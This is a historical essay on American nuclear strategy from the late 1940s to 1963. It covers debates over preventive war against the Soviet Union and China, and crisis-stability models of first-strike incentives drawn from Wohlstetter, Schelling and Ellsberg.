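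The weakest part of the case for preventive war was the assumption that war was coming anyway. Kennan had argued that the Kremlin was "under no ideological compulsion to accomplish its purposes in a hurry", because according to Marxist doctrine capitalism would collapse without Soviet help. If Kennan was right, the West could forgo a preventive war and still avoid a later one. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's files, counts his reading of Stalin among the reasons why Washington did not exploit its atomic monopoly.

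### What the American stockpile could do

For most of its atomic monopoly, the United States could not have fought the war that advocates of a preventive strike imagined. By the official count it had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In early 1948 only about thirty of its aircraft could carry one, and a team of specialists needed about two days to assemble each bomb. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe during the Berlin crisis that July to signal American resolve, but Holloway notes that they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew completed the mission as planned.

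The most important evidence against a quick victory came from the committee that evaluated Trojan. Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force led it, with two officers from each service. The committee examined the plan's opening phase, atomic attacks on seventy Soviet urban areas over about thirty days. It estimated that the attacks would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, with especially heavy damage to the oil industry. It expected them to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties.

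But the attacks "would not, per se, bring about capitulation". Most Soviet citizens would see them as proof of the official propaganda about foreign powers, and would become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although shortages, above all of fuel, would gradually weaken it. The estimated death toll was less than a tenth of the 28 million people in the target cities. The Soviet Union had gone on fighting in the Second World War despite a death toll roughly ten times as high.

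These findings were optimistic in one respect, because the committee had been told to assume that every bomb would reach its target. Another Pentagon body, the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, examined that question and reported in early 1950 that it expected most of the bombs to get through, but with heavy bomber losses, particularly by day. It also warned that shortages at overseas bases could delay the offensive. Those bases were essential because most American bombers could not fly from the United States to their targets and back. In 1947, one Air Force officer had proposed that crews fly one-way missions.

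Trojan was a plan for responding to an attack. A surprise attack would probably have reduced bomber losses, but it could not have improved on an estimate that already assumed no bombers would be lost before reaching their targets, and it would not have removed the Soviet army from central Europe.

Harmon's committee still considered the bomb the only means of quickly inflicting serious damage on the Soviet war effort, and wanted the United States to be able to deliver as many bombs as possible. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, but regarded the psychological findings as informed opinion rather than firm evidence. Gentile concludes from the report that striking first and hard could be a credible way of fighting. That could have been true of a strike that opened a long war. In the condition for attacking, the committee's findings reduce p₁, the chance of winning now, which advocates of preventive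 war had assumed was close to 1. They also raise c, the cost of the war, much of which would have fallen on America's allies.

The Joint Chiefs accepted the implications in Offtackle, the emergency war plan they approved in December 1949. According to Holloway, its planners expected that strategic bombing could not stop the Soviet offensives and that Western forces would be too weak to hold Western Europe. The allies would try to keep Britain and North Africa, continue bombing and eventually fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had in 1944. Britain and France, which the United States had signed a treaty to defend in April 1949, would therefore have had to risk bombing and occupation for the sake of an American advantage.

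### The rejection in NSC-68

Nitze and his colleagues knew these estimates when they considered preventive war in 1950. They wrote that the United States could strike a powerful blow with atomic weapons, but that this alone would probably not make the Kremlin surrender. Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia, and in the long struggle that followed, Western Europe would lose its free institutions and much of its capacity to recover. They added that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and that many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt it was a just war. Because the military estimates also weighed against an attack, it is unclear whether the moral objections were decisive.

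NSC 68 argued that even if the United States won such a war, it would be difficult to create a satisfactory international order afterwards, and the country would be little closer to winning the ideological struggle. The war would have achieved less than its advocates supposed, just as a raid on a weapons programme may only delay it.

NSC 68 called for American forces to be ready to strike as soon as the Soviet Union attacked and, if possible, before the Soviet blow landed. Striking first in this way is called pre-emption, and it remained part of American thinking after the government had rejected preventive war.

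### Eisenhower and the studies of 1953–1954

The military argument for an early attack was strongest after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In 1953 the American stockpile passed 1,100 warheads, while the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many. The United States had tested a ten-megaton hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb in August 1953. American officers could now plan a far more destructive offensive than Trojan, but they expected the opportunity to disappear within a few years.

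In 1953 a panel chaired by James Doolittle, a retired Air Force general, suggested giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms or face war. Gilbert recounts the proposal in *Preempt or Prevent*, drawing on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. It was similar to Russell's proposal but added a deadline. An Air Force paper of August 1953, *The Coming National Crisis*, warned that the military position would soon become unmanageable, and that the United States would have to choose between relying on the goodwill of Soviet leaders and being ready for general war.

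In the spring of 1954, the Joint Chiefs' Advance Study Group proposed that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to every principle on which the nation was founded. The group's job was to examine options, and it had no authority to make policy, but it did brief the president.

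Eisenhower had also considered preventive war. In his September 1953 letter to Dulles, he wondered whether Americans' duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the most favourable moment. In June 1954 he asked the National Security Council whether the United States should get ready to fight the Soviet Union, and said he had raised the question at earlier meetings, never facetiously. But in the same month he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory, describing a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok, without government or communications. He told them that the only victory in any war would come through the imagination, dedication and work they put into avoiding it.

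He also had to consider how the Soviet Union could retaliate. A special subcommittee of the National Security Council estimated that a Soviet attack could cause at most about 9 million casualties in the United States in 1953 and 12.5 million in 1955. Its report is in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954*. A first strike would have reduced that damage but could not have been relied on to prevent it. *Briefing WSEG 12*, a Pentagon study of the mid-1950s, calculated that even if only 5 per cent of Soviet aircraft survived an American attack, a share it considered improbably low, they could still carry 75 weapons against the United States. Western Europe was in greater danger because it was closer to the Soviet Union.

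Asked about preventive war at a press conference on 11 August 1954, Eisenhower said it was an impossibility because it would leave cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead or mangled. "That isn't preventive war; that is war," he said, adding that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it. NSC 5501, the policy paper he approved in January 1955, instructed the United States and its allies to reject preventive war and any action intended to provoke war. The ban on provocation went further than his press conference answer, since rejecting only a surprise attack would have left the administration free to try to provoke Moscow into starting a war.

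### How seriously did Washington take the idea?

Historians long treated these episodes as the work of a few extremists. Brodie, who had followed the debate closely, wrote in 1959 that before about 1950 preventive war was a "live issue" only among "a very small but earnest minority". Trachtenberg challenged this view in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), using newly opened files. He found wide support for preventive war inside the government, and argued that concern about the shifting nuclear balance influenced policy well beyond the proposals for war. Officials tended to be cautious when they thought the United States was weak, as in the first part of the Korean War, and bolder once rearmament had taken effect.

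NSC-68 rejected preventive war, but Trachtenberg (1999) argues in *Making Grand Strategy* that it also rejected simple containment. It called for "calculated and gradual coercion" to push Soviet power back, and Nitze later wrote that the strategy looked toward "taking increased risks of general war". A government following it would have built overwhelming forces and then pressed its demands, accepting that Moscow might fight, rather than attacking without warning. This is closer to Copeland's account of declining powers choosing confrontation than to anything Anderson proposed.

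Truman's government never carried out the strategy. Rearmament took two years to change the balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. In January 1953 Nitze complained that the United States was turning into "a sort of hedge-hog", unattractive to attack but not very worrying to its enemies. Eisenhower reduced military spending, and Dulles opposed an aggressive policy. By the end of 1954, in Trachtenberg's account, Washington had settled for an essentially defensive policy.

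*NSC-68*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, differs from Trachtenberg in emphasising deterrence and the hope that American strength would make Moscow accept coexistence. The biographer denies that the document's drafters wanted a vast nuclear arsenal to cow the Soviet Union into submission. Gentile, whose view is closer to Trachtenberg's, argues that American planners before 1950 were preparing to win a war, not to deter one, and that Truman projected a later idea of deterrence back onto those years in his memoirs. This helps explain how officers could discuss striking first as ordinary military logic, but planning to win a war does not mean wanting to start one.

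The reviews by Jervis and colleagues also raise doubts about Trachtenberg's method. Stephen Schuker and Jost Dülffer question whether historians have enough documents to be confident of many of his arguments. Robert Jervis doubts his habit of fitting scattered actions into a coherent picture, since leaders often improvise and follow contradictory policies. In the summer of 1954, for example, Eisenhower took preventive war seriously enough to raise it repeatedly with his advisers, as Trachtenberg argues. But he was also asking his generals what use a victory would be, and the record contains no order from him to prepare such a war.

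## Crisis stability: when striking first pays

Eisenhower rejected preventive war but did not rule out pre-emption. Two governments that both preferred peace could therefore still fight a nuclear war because each feared that the other was about to start one. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first, even when it thinks war is likely. Analysts at RAND worked out in the late 1950s what this requires, and concluded that a large stockpile does not guarantee it.

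### Weapons that survive an attack

Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), a RAND paper published in *Foreign Affairs* the following January, argued that a country can deter an attack only if it can strike back after suffering one. The paper rejected the belief, held by many politicians and commentators in the 1950s, that deterrence was automatic once both sides had hydrogen bombs. Matching the enemy's bombers and missiles does not give a country the ability to strike back, because one outdated atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many modern weapons on the ground.

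The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still appeal only to "an insane adventurer". Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites in extremely strong shelters, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving so large an attack. Any bombers already in the air would have to get past an alert air defence.

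Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. A country has to afford it in peacetime and run it without serious accidents. The force must then survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the defences, and destroy its targets even if the enemy has built shelters. If 70 per cent of the remaining force gets over each of the last five hurdles, only 17 per cent of the original force destroys its targets.

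No weapon was good at all six. The new Polaris submarines could hide from an attack, but it was hard to get orders to them, and their small missiles might do little against a sheltered population. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons would kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000, but that about sixty would be needed if the inhabitants had strong blast shelters. Spreading bombers over more bases was expensive. One missile costing $16 million could destroy a squadron worth half a billion dollars, and even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

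He also doubted that the prospect of terrible losses would always deter an attack. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If its leaders expected a disastrous defeat in a smaller war, or a revolt spreading from Eastern Europe, they might consider a surprise attack the smaller risk.

Wohlstetter expected the Soviet ability to attack without warning to grow faster than it did. In late 1961 American intelligence could find only four Soviet intercontinental missiles, all at a test site, and the Soviet force was then more exposed than the American one. But his argument applies to either side, so it implies that the Americans should have worried about the weakness of Soviet forces as well as their own.

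### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained why. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he suspects the burglar thinks so. Either could kill the other in self-defense, although neither wanted a fight.

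Whether a government in this position should attack depends on three quantities. Let F be what it loses if it strikes first, L what it loses if the rival strikes first, and p the chance that the rival is about to strike. Peace costs nothing. If the government waits, its expected loss is pL. If it attacks, it loses F. It therefore does better to strike when pL is greater than F, or:

p > F/L

If F is 30 and L is 100, the threshold is 0.3. A government that sees a 20 per cent chance of an attack will wait, but at 40 per cent it will strike, even though it thinks the rival probably won't attack. If the rival has secure forces, a first strike destroys few of them, and the retaliation is nearly as bad as the attack would have been. If F is therefore 95, the threshold is 0.95, and the government must be almost certain that an attack is coming before it strikes.

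In another RAND paper, *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Daniel Ellsberg (1960) called this threshold the "critical risk". His version also covers governments that expect to lose something even if there is no war. If that loss is N, the threshold becomes (F − N)/(L − N). N can stand for what a declining state expects to concede later, so the formula links the fear of surprise attack to the preventive motive.

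| Situation of the government deciding | F | L | N | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's forces exposed | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Rival's forces secure | 95 | 100 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Rival's forces exposed, peace costly | 30 | 100 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Rival's forces secure, peace costly | 95 | 100 | 20 | 0.94 |
| Rival adds exposed missiles nearby | 30 | 150 | 0 | 0.20 |

A worse peace makes the first government much more willing to attack when its rival's forces are exposed, but hardly changes its decision when they are secure. If N rises as high as F, the threshold falls to zero, and the government has a reason to start a preventive war against a rival it does not fear at all.

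The last row is based on Ellsberg's example of placing unprotected American missiles in Europe. These missiles would add little to American retaliation, because Soviet weapons could destroy them without warning, so F for Moscow would hardly change. But they would make an American first strike more damaging, which raises L. Moscow's threshold would fall, and Moscow would also have more reason to expect an American attack. Washington was then sending Thor and Jupiter missiles to its European allies in response to Soviet rocketry. Wohlstetter pointed out that their liquid oxygen fuel made them slow to launch, and that the allies would have to agree to any launch.

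### How fear feeds on itself

Schelling asked whether two calm and rational governments could reason their way into a war neither wanted. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. Each government also has some chance of attacking when it should not, through madness or error, and both know these chances.

If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, waiting is worth 0.64 to each and attacking only 0.4. Both wait, and thinking about what the other is thinking does not change the result. But if one side's chance of attacking irrationally is over 50 per cent, the other does better to attack, and since both can see this, both attack. (The simple formula gives a threshold of one third for these values. Schelling's is higher because an attacker who meets an attack already under way does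 worse than one who achieves surprise.) In this version, the original danger either is large enough to start a war or stays as it was, so suspicion does not build up gradually.

Fear builds up on both sides if a frightened government becomes more likely to attack by mistake. In Schelling's example of a householder facing a burglar, the householder's hand shakes, the burglar sees it and becomes more nervous, and the householder then has more to fear. Schelling found a counterpart in military warning systems, which can mistake an aircraft for a seagull or the reverse. For a given amount of money, officers can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. When they think an attack is likely, they demand less evidence before responding, so a false alarm is more likely to start a war. This puts the rival in greater danger, so it demands less evidence too.

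The threshold affects how strongly each side reacts. A government that would strike first if it thought an enemy attack 30 per cent likely cannot wait for conclusive proof, while one with a threshold of 95 per cent can. Suppose that each side has a 10 per cent chance of attacking by mistake in a crisis. Each percentage point of danger it sees in the other adds 0.8 points to that chance if forces are exposed, but only 0.2 if they are secure.

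| Round of adjustment | Chance of attack, exposed forces | Chance of attack, secure forces |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 12% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 33.6% | 12.5% |

With exposed forces, the danger passes the 30 per cent threshold in the fourth round, and each government then has a reason to attack deliberately. With secure forces, the danger levels off at 12.5 per cent, far below the 95 per cent threshold. The rates of reaction are invented, and nobody has a good way of measuring them. But the example shows how one side's low threshold raises the other's p, which the simple formula leaves out.

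Schelling concluded that in the symmetrical version of his model, both sides would be safer if neither had a warning system, because the extra false alarms do more harm than the warning does good. He also argued that a richer power might gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or even by visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise. He compared the two governments to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, where if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

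### The American advantage of 1961–1963

American officials had to consider a first strike in practice during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when Moscow was threatening to give East Germany control of the routes into West Berlin. On 20 July, Kennedy and the National Security Council heard a briefing by the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret panel that estimated the results of a nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) describes the scenario as a Soviet surprise attack in the autumn of 1963, beginning with submarine missiles fired at American bomber bases. Between 48 and 71 million Americans would die, and American retaliation would kill 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China within a month. Kennedy's remark to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race," may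 have followed this briefing.

A 1994 article in The American Prospect had given a very different account, based on notes that Colonel Howard Burris wrote for Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who was absent. According to Burris, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the study assumed "a surprise attack in late 1963, preceded by a period of heightened tensions". Burris did not record who would attack whom. The article concluded that the officers had presented a plan for an American first strike when American missile superiority would be greatest. When Kennedy asked about an attack in the winter of 1962, Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, answered that it would be much less effective because there would be considerably fewer missiles. The article took these to be American missiles.

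The evidence favours the view that this was a routine assessment. The declassified summary describes a Soviet attack followed by American retaliation. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee (1958) had earlier modelled a Soviet surprise attack in mid-1961, so a date two or three years ahead was normal. The panel's mandate, recorded in the National Security Council's *Report by the Net Evaluation Subcommittee*, was to estimate how much direct injury the Soviet Union could do to the continental United States. The Center for Public Integrity counted forty-four people at the 1961 briefing, which would have been a large audience for a secret plan of attack. According to Burris's notes, Kennedy asked whether anyone had ever assessed the damage that a pre-emptive attack would do to the Soviet Union, and he is unlikely to have asked this if he had just heard such an assessment.

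The magazine had better grounds for suspecting that American officers thought seriously about striking first. Pre-emption was part of American war planning well before 1962, and the subcommittee's work had some connection to that planning. Its staff had studied Soviet targets for the 1963 period, and a Joint Chiefs of Staff (1961) briefing on the war plan described the study as important to solving the targeting problem.

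Seven weeks after the July briefing, Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on Bundy's staff, examined an American first strike more closely in a paper on air planning and Berlin, dated 5 September. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961) described him as reportedly having "considerable status and influence". Kaysen considered the existing war plan essentially a second-strike plan. Bundy had told Kennedy in July that it called for "shooting off everything we have in one shot". An operation of that size would be hard to hide, and if it destroyed Soviet cities, Moscow would have no reason to spare American ones. Kaysen instead outlined a much smaller surprise attack on the bases from which Soviet bombers and missiles could reach the United States.

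This was an attempt to lower F. Fewer Soviet weapons would survive a surprise attack, and Soviet leaders might hold those back while their cities were intact. But the plan depended on finding nearly every weapon, and Soviet medium-range forces could still devastate Western Europe. The crisis ended without an attack.

In 1962 the subcommittee examined wars that began with a pre-emptive strike by one side or the other, and judged that the balance would favour the United States in both cases. A year later it no longer found an advantage. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963) gives figures for a war in July 1964:

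| Who strikes first | Soviet weapons reaching the US | Megatons | American dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 409 | 2,584 | 93 million |
| United States | 108 | 662 | 63 million |

An American first strike would have kept about three-quarters of the Soviet explosive power from reaching the United States, but it would have prevented only a third of the American deaths. The Soviet planners in the exercise aimed their surviving weapons at cities, where relatively few were enough to kill tens of millions. If F is 63 and L is 93, the American threshold is 0.68, so even with a large lead in warheads, the president would have had to think a Soviet attack about twice as likely as not before a first strike could be expected to save American lives.

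By contrast, about 140 million Soviet citizens would have died whichever side struck first. Attacking first would have saved few of them, so Moscow's threshold, measured in its own dead, was close to 1. Ellsberg had suggested that the reciprocal fear of surprise attack matters most when both sides' thresholds are low. On these figures neither threshold was low, and the Soviet one was so high that a spiral of fear should have been unlikely to start.

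For these estimates, the subcommittee assumed that both sides had been on high alert for days and that American forces would attack Soviet cities as well as weapons. It therefore did not test the surprise attack that Kaysen had in mind. A smaller and better concealed strike might have led to fewer American deaths if it succeeded, but planners could not promise that it would. The trend was also unfavourable. The subcommittee expected that by 1968 a Soviet first strike would kill 134 million Americans, and it concluded that neither country could avoid very severe damage, whoever began the war.

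Kennedy heard these findings on 12 September 1963 and concluded that the two powers had reached a "nuclear stalemate". The United States still had far more weapons, but it could no longer expect to escape disaster by using them first.

### Submarines, silos and the ABM Treaty

The usual remedy was to protect the forces that would retaliate. Schelling wrote that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 that each had a 10 per cent chance of surviving. The 200 would also be less provocative, because 2,000 exposed bombers would be useful mainly for striking first.

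A submarine at sea is safe as long as the enemy cannot find it. Early submarine-launched missiles were accurate enough to destroy a city but too inaccurate to be much use against protected weapons. Schelling called such a weapon "profoundly defensive" because its owner has no incentive to fire it first, although in most moral and political discussion a weapon that is good only for killing civilians seems the worst kind.

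An underground silo protects a missile by making the attacker use up its own weapons. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and each warhead has an even chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. An attacker that fires all 1,000 destroys about 500 of the other side's missiles and has none left. Schelling pointed out that lower limits on missile numbers, usually considered safer, can be more dangerous once surprise attack is taken into account. At the same odds, a limit of 20 missiles a side would leave the victim with only about ten, which might not be enough to deter an attack.

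This arithmetic changed in the 1970s, when both countries put several warheads on each missile. With ten warheads per missile, an attacker could aim two at each of 1,000 silos by firing only 200 missiles. If each warhead had a 50 per cent chance of destroying its silo, the attacker would expect to destroy 750 silos. If the chance were 90 per cent, only about ten would survive.

Missile defence also affects the gain from striking first, depending on what it protects. Protecting missile silos helps to preserve retaliation, but protecting cities may undermine it, because a defence far too weak to stop a full attack might stop what is left of an enemy's force after a first strike. In the 1963 evaluation, a defence able to stop 100 weapons would have stopped a quarter of the Soviet first strike, but more than nine-tenths of the Soviet retaliation. A rival that sees such a defence being built has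 reason to fear that its owner is preparing to attack.

The subcommittee concluded that an effective nationwide missile defence would change the results of a nuclear war more than any other military development. It also showed how hard such a defence would be to achieve. In one test, it assumed that 23 American cities had missile defences. The Soviet Union could exhaust these with about 3,600 warheads or decoy-like "re-entry bodies" and then destroy the cities, or it could instead explode 136 large warheads outside the defences' range. Fallout from those explosions would kill 47 million people in the defended cities, although shelters could save 30 million of them.

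The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, banned nationwide defences. It allowed each country two sites, one protecting its capital and the other a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. By then each side had far too many warheads for 100 interceptors to make much difference, so both could be fairly sure their retaliation would get through. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

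*In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) describes a long contest in Washington between officials who believed that only a clear American lead would deter Moscow and others who thought Americans would be safer if both countries were equally vulnerable to attack. The second view prevailed for about a decade after the Cuban missile crisis, then lost ground from the mid-1970s. Both camps could appeal to Wohlstetter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on his essay, concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". Building more weapons is a reasonable response to uncertainty about how many will survive. But if the additional weapons can also destroy the enemy's forces, they make the enemy readier to strike first, which cancels some of the security they add.

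### Smaller wars under a stable balance

If neither side can gain from starting a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a smaller one. This is the stability–instability paradox, usually credited to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Rusk raised a version of it at the September 1963 meeting. When General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, said that nuclear war was impossible if rational men controlled governments, Rusk replied that if both sides believed this, one of them would be tempted to push the other "beyond its tolerance level".

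Schelling argued that a limited war always carries some risk of becoming a total one. Governments act on incomplete information, officers misunderstand orders, and leaders commit themselves to positions they cannot easily abandon. Neither side can be sure of stopping the escalation in time, so the risk discourages both from starting a limited war. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Troops in Europe could therefore deter an invasion even if nobody believed that the United States would deliberately sacrifice its cities to avenge them.

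This argument is persuasive, but the threat works only if escalation remains possible, so a perfectly stable balance would remove it. Planners who make nuclear forces more secure therefore accept a somewhat higher risk of smaller wars in return for a lower risk of all-out nuclear war.

The historical evidence for the paradox is mixed. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and kept the war limited. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, when both countries had the bomb, but the paradox does not explain that case well because China did not yet have a secure second-strike force. A limited war can also weaken nuclear stability. Ellsberg noted that losses in such a war make the absence of all-out war less attractive, which raises N and lowers the threshold.

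### Better counterforce weapons

Forces that are secure today may become vulnerable. Accurate warheads reduce the protection silos give, and better sensors and faster analysis of their data could expose submarines and mobile missiles. If F falls from 95 to 60, the threshold falls to 0.6. The weaker side may react before its rival has perfected these technologies, by giving more officers authority to fire or by planning to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. By the 1970s American satellites gave about 25 minutes' notice, which made launch on warning possible but left very little time to recognise a false alarm.

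An attacker needs an extremely high success rate against each submarine to destroy all of an enemy's submarines at sea. If a country has ten at sea and its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is only 35 per cent. If the chance for each is 99 per cent, that rises to about 90 per cent. A breakthrough in detection would probably affect every submarine at once, so the chances would not be independent, and the attacker might succeed completely or fail badly. A leader could not easily learn which would happen without attacking.

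Recent writing on AI has revived this worry. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) include nuclear instability among the catastrophic risks of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They are responding to people who expect the winner to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough superiority to dominate the world completely. Against a nuclear-armed rival, that would have to include some way of destroying, disabling or intercepting its second-strike force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would bring such dominance, but they also argue that expecting it to do so could itself give states a reason for preventive war, particularly if the leading state could not commit itself to restraint.

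## American plans to stop the Chinese bomb, 1961–1963

When Kennedy concluded in September 1963 that the United States and the Soviet Union had reached a nuclear stalemate, China still had no nuclear weapons, so it could not retaliate with them if its plants were attacked. But it had a very large army close to several American allies, and its 1950 alliance with the Soviet Union was still formally in force. The American officials who studied an attack that year therefore kept asking what Moscow would do.

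### Why Kennedy feared a Chinese test

Walt Rostow, the director of the State Department's Policy Planning Council, recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". This is one man's recollection, like Foster's story about the anonymous airplane, but records from 1963 support it. According to Burr and Richelson, Bundy told John McCone, the director of the CIA, on 10 January that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly as to be "intolerable", and that the United States should be ready to take "some form of action" unless the Chinese agreed to stop. Twelve days later Kennedy told the National Security Council that the Chinese would be "our major antagonists of the late 60's and beyond".

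He also told the council that the main purpose of a nuclear test ban, which American and British diplomats were negotiating with Moscow, was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. A ban could do this because a country has little reason to trust a new weapon it cannot test. But China was not taking part in the talks and showed no sign of accepting a ban, so the treaty could serve Kennedy's purpose only if somebody made China comply.

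Officials expected a test to strengthen China's position in Asia even if China never used the bomb. State Department planners wrote in September 1961 that many Asians would take a test as evidence that communism was "the wave of the future" and that China's way of developing its economy worked. Neighbouring governments might then move closer to Beijing and loosen their ties with Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also thought a nuclear-armed China would be more "truculent and militant", according to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014).

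George McGhee, Rostow's predecessor, suggested encouraging India to test a bomb before China did, and perhaps helping it. Rusk refused, saying that this would start the United States down "a jungle path from which I see no exit". He did approve a propaganda campaign. The USIA's *Message From the United States Information Agency to All Principal USIS Posts* told staff abroad how officials hoped to blunt the psychological effect of a test in advance. They spread the idea that the Chinese were behind schedule, so that people would react to the explosion by asking what had taken so long. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) adds that the CIA was to write articles for foreign newspapers to print without naming the source.

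Further proliferation was harder to counter with publicity. CIA analysts wrote in early 1961 that if China or Israel acquired the bomb, their rivals might want one too, and that each additional nuclear state would raise the chances of "irrational and desperate action". India, which lost a border war to China in 1962, was the country most likely to follow. Rusk told the Canadian foreign minister in December 1963 that China accounted for 95 per cent of the American interest in a non-proliferation agreement.

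Mao Zedong had also spoken casually about nuclear war, and some officials feared that he might risk one. In March 1963 the CIA's daily bulletin reported a claim, apparently from a Soviet official, that Chinese leaders expected a nuclear war to destroy capitalism and leave "Chinese survivors to build a new world". The Soviets were then in a bitter ideological quarrel with Beijing, which gave them a motive to make its leaders sound reckless, but American analysts had independently reached a similar view. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes a 1960 intelligence estimate whose drafters feared that China's "arrogant self-confidence" and "revolutionary fervor" would lead it to misjudge risks, especially once it had the bomb.

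The fear that Mao would be willing to use the bomb was the weakest of Kennedy's reasons for alarm. RAND analysts told the Air Force in 1962 that Chinese policy would probably remain "cautious and rational", and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed in May 1963. Mao had decided to build the bomb in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. He told his colleagues the following year that China had to have it "if we don't want to be bullied". Kennedy's fears about prestige and proliferation were better founded, because they did not depend on Mao being willing to use the bomb.

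### The Joint Chiefs' list

In February 1963 Nitze, by then an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs how the United States might use persuasion, pressure or coercion to make China sign a test ban. They answered on 29 April with a long list that began with diplomacy and propaganda and included inducements such as trade, food aid and membership of international organisations. The direct measures included a naval blockade and sabotage or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists, who had lost the civil war in 1949 and now governed Taiwan. The Chiefs also listed a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border, conventional bombing of the nuclear plants, and a tactical nuclear strike on a "selected" Chinese target.

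Starting a second Korean War would have been far out of proportion to the aim of getting China to sign an arms control treaty. The list is best read as an inventory of what was physically possible. General LeMay, who signed the covering note as acting chairman, did not recommend the more violent items. He called it "unrealistic to use overt military force", because even if force made China sign a test ban, nothing would ensure that China complied. This advice carries some weight because LeMay had a reputation for favouring early and heavy bombing.

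His objection, a version of the commitment problem, does not apply to bombing the plants, which would have delayed the programme whatever China promised. The Chiefs believed that American aircraft could destroy the plants they had identified. But they expected China to retaliate, possibly by attacking American allies in Asia, and thought the United States might then need tactical nuclear weapons to stop it. LeMay added that unilateral action would be hard to justify to world opinion.

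The Chiefs thought the prospects would be much better if Moscow took part or at least consented. For air strikes, they wrote, Soviet cooperation could "well be the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence". In the condition for attacking, Soviet consent would lower c, the cost of the war, by removing the most dangerous ally China might call on. The Chiefs doubted that Moscow would agree, but civilian officials were more hopeful.

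### The price of Soviet help

American officials had some reason to hope for Soviet help. The Soviet Union had begun withdrawing its support for the Chinese nuclear programme in 1959 and had never delivered a sample bomb it had promised. Since August 1962 it had also responded favourably to American proposals for a non-proliferation agreement, despite angry Chinese protests. When Harriman wrote to Kennedy in January 1963 about compelling China to stop, he suggested a wider understanding that would also cover Germany. Soviet leaders dreaded a West German bomb much as Kennedy dreaded a Chinese one, and each government could help relieve the other's fear.

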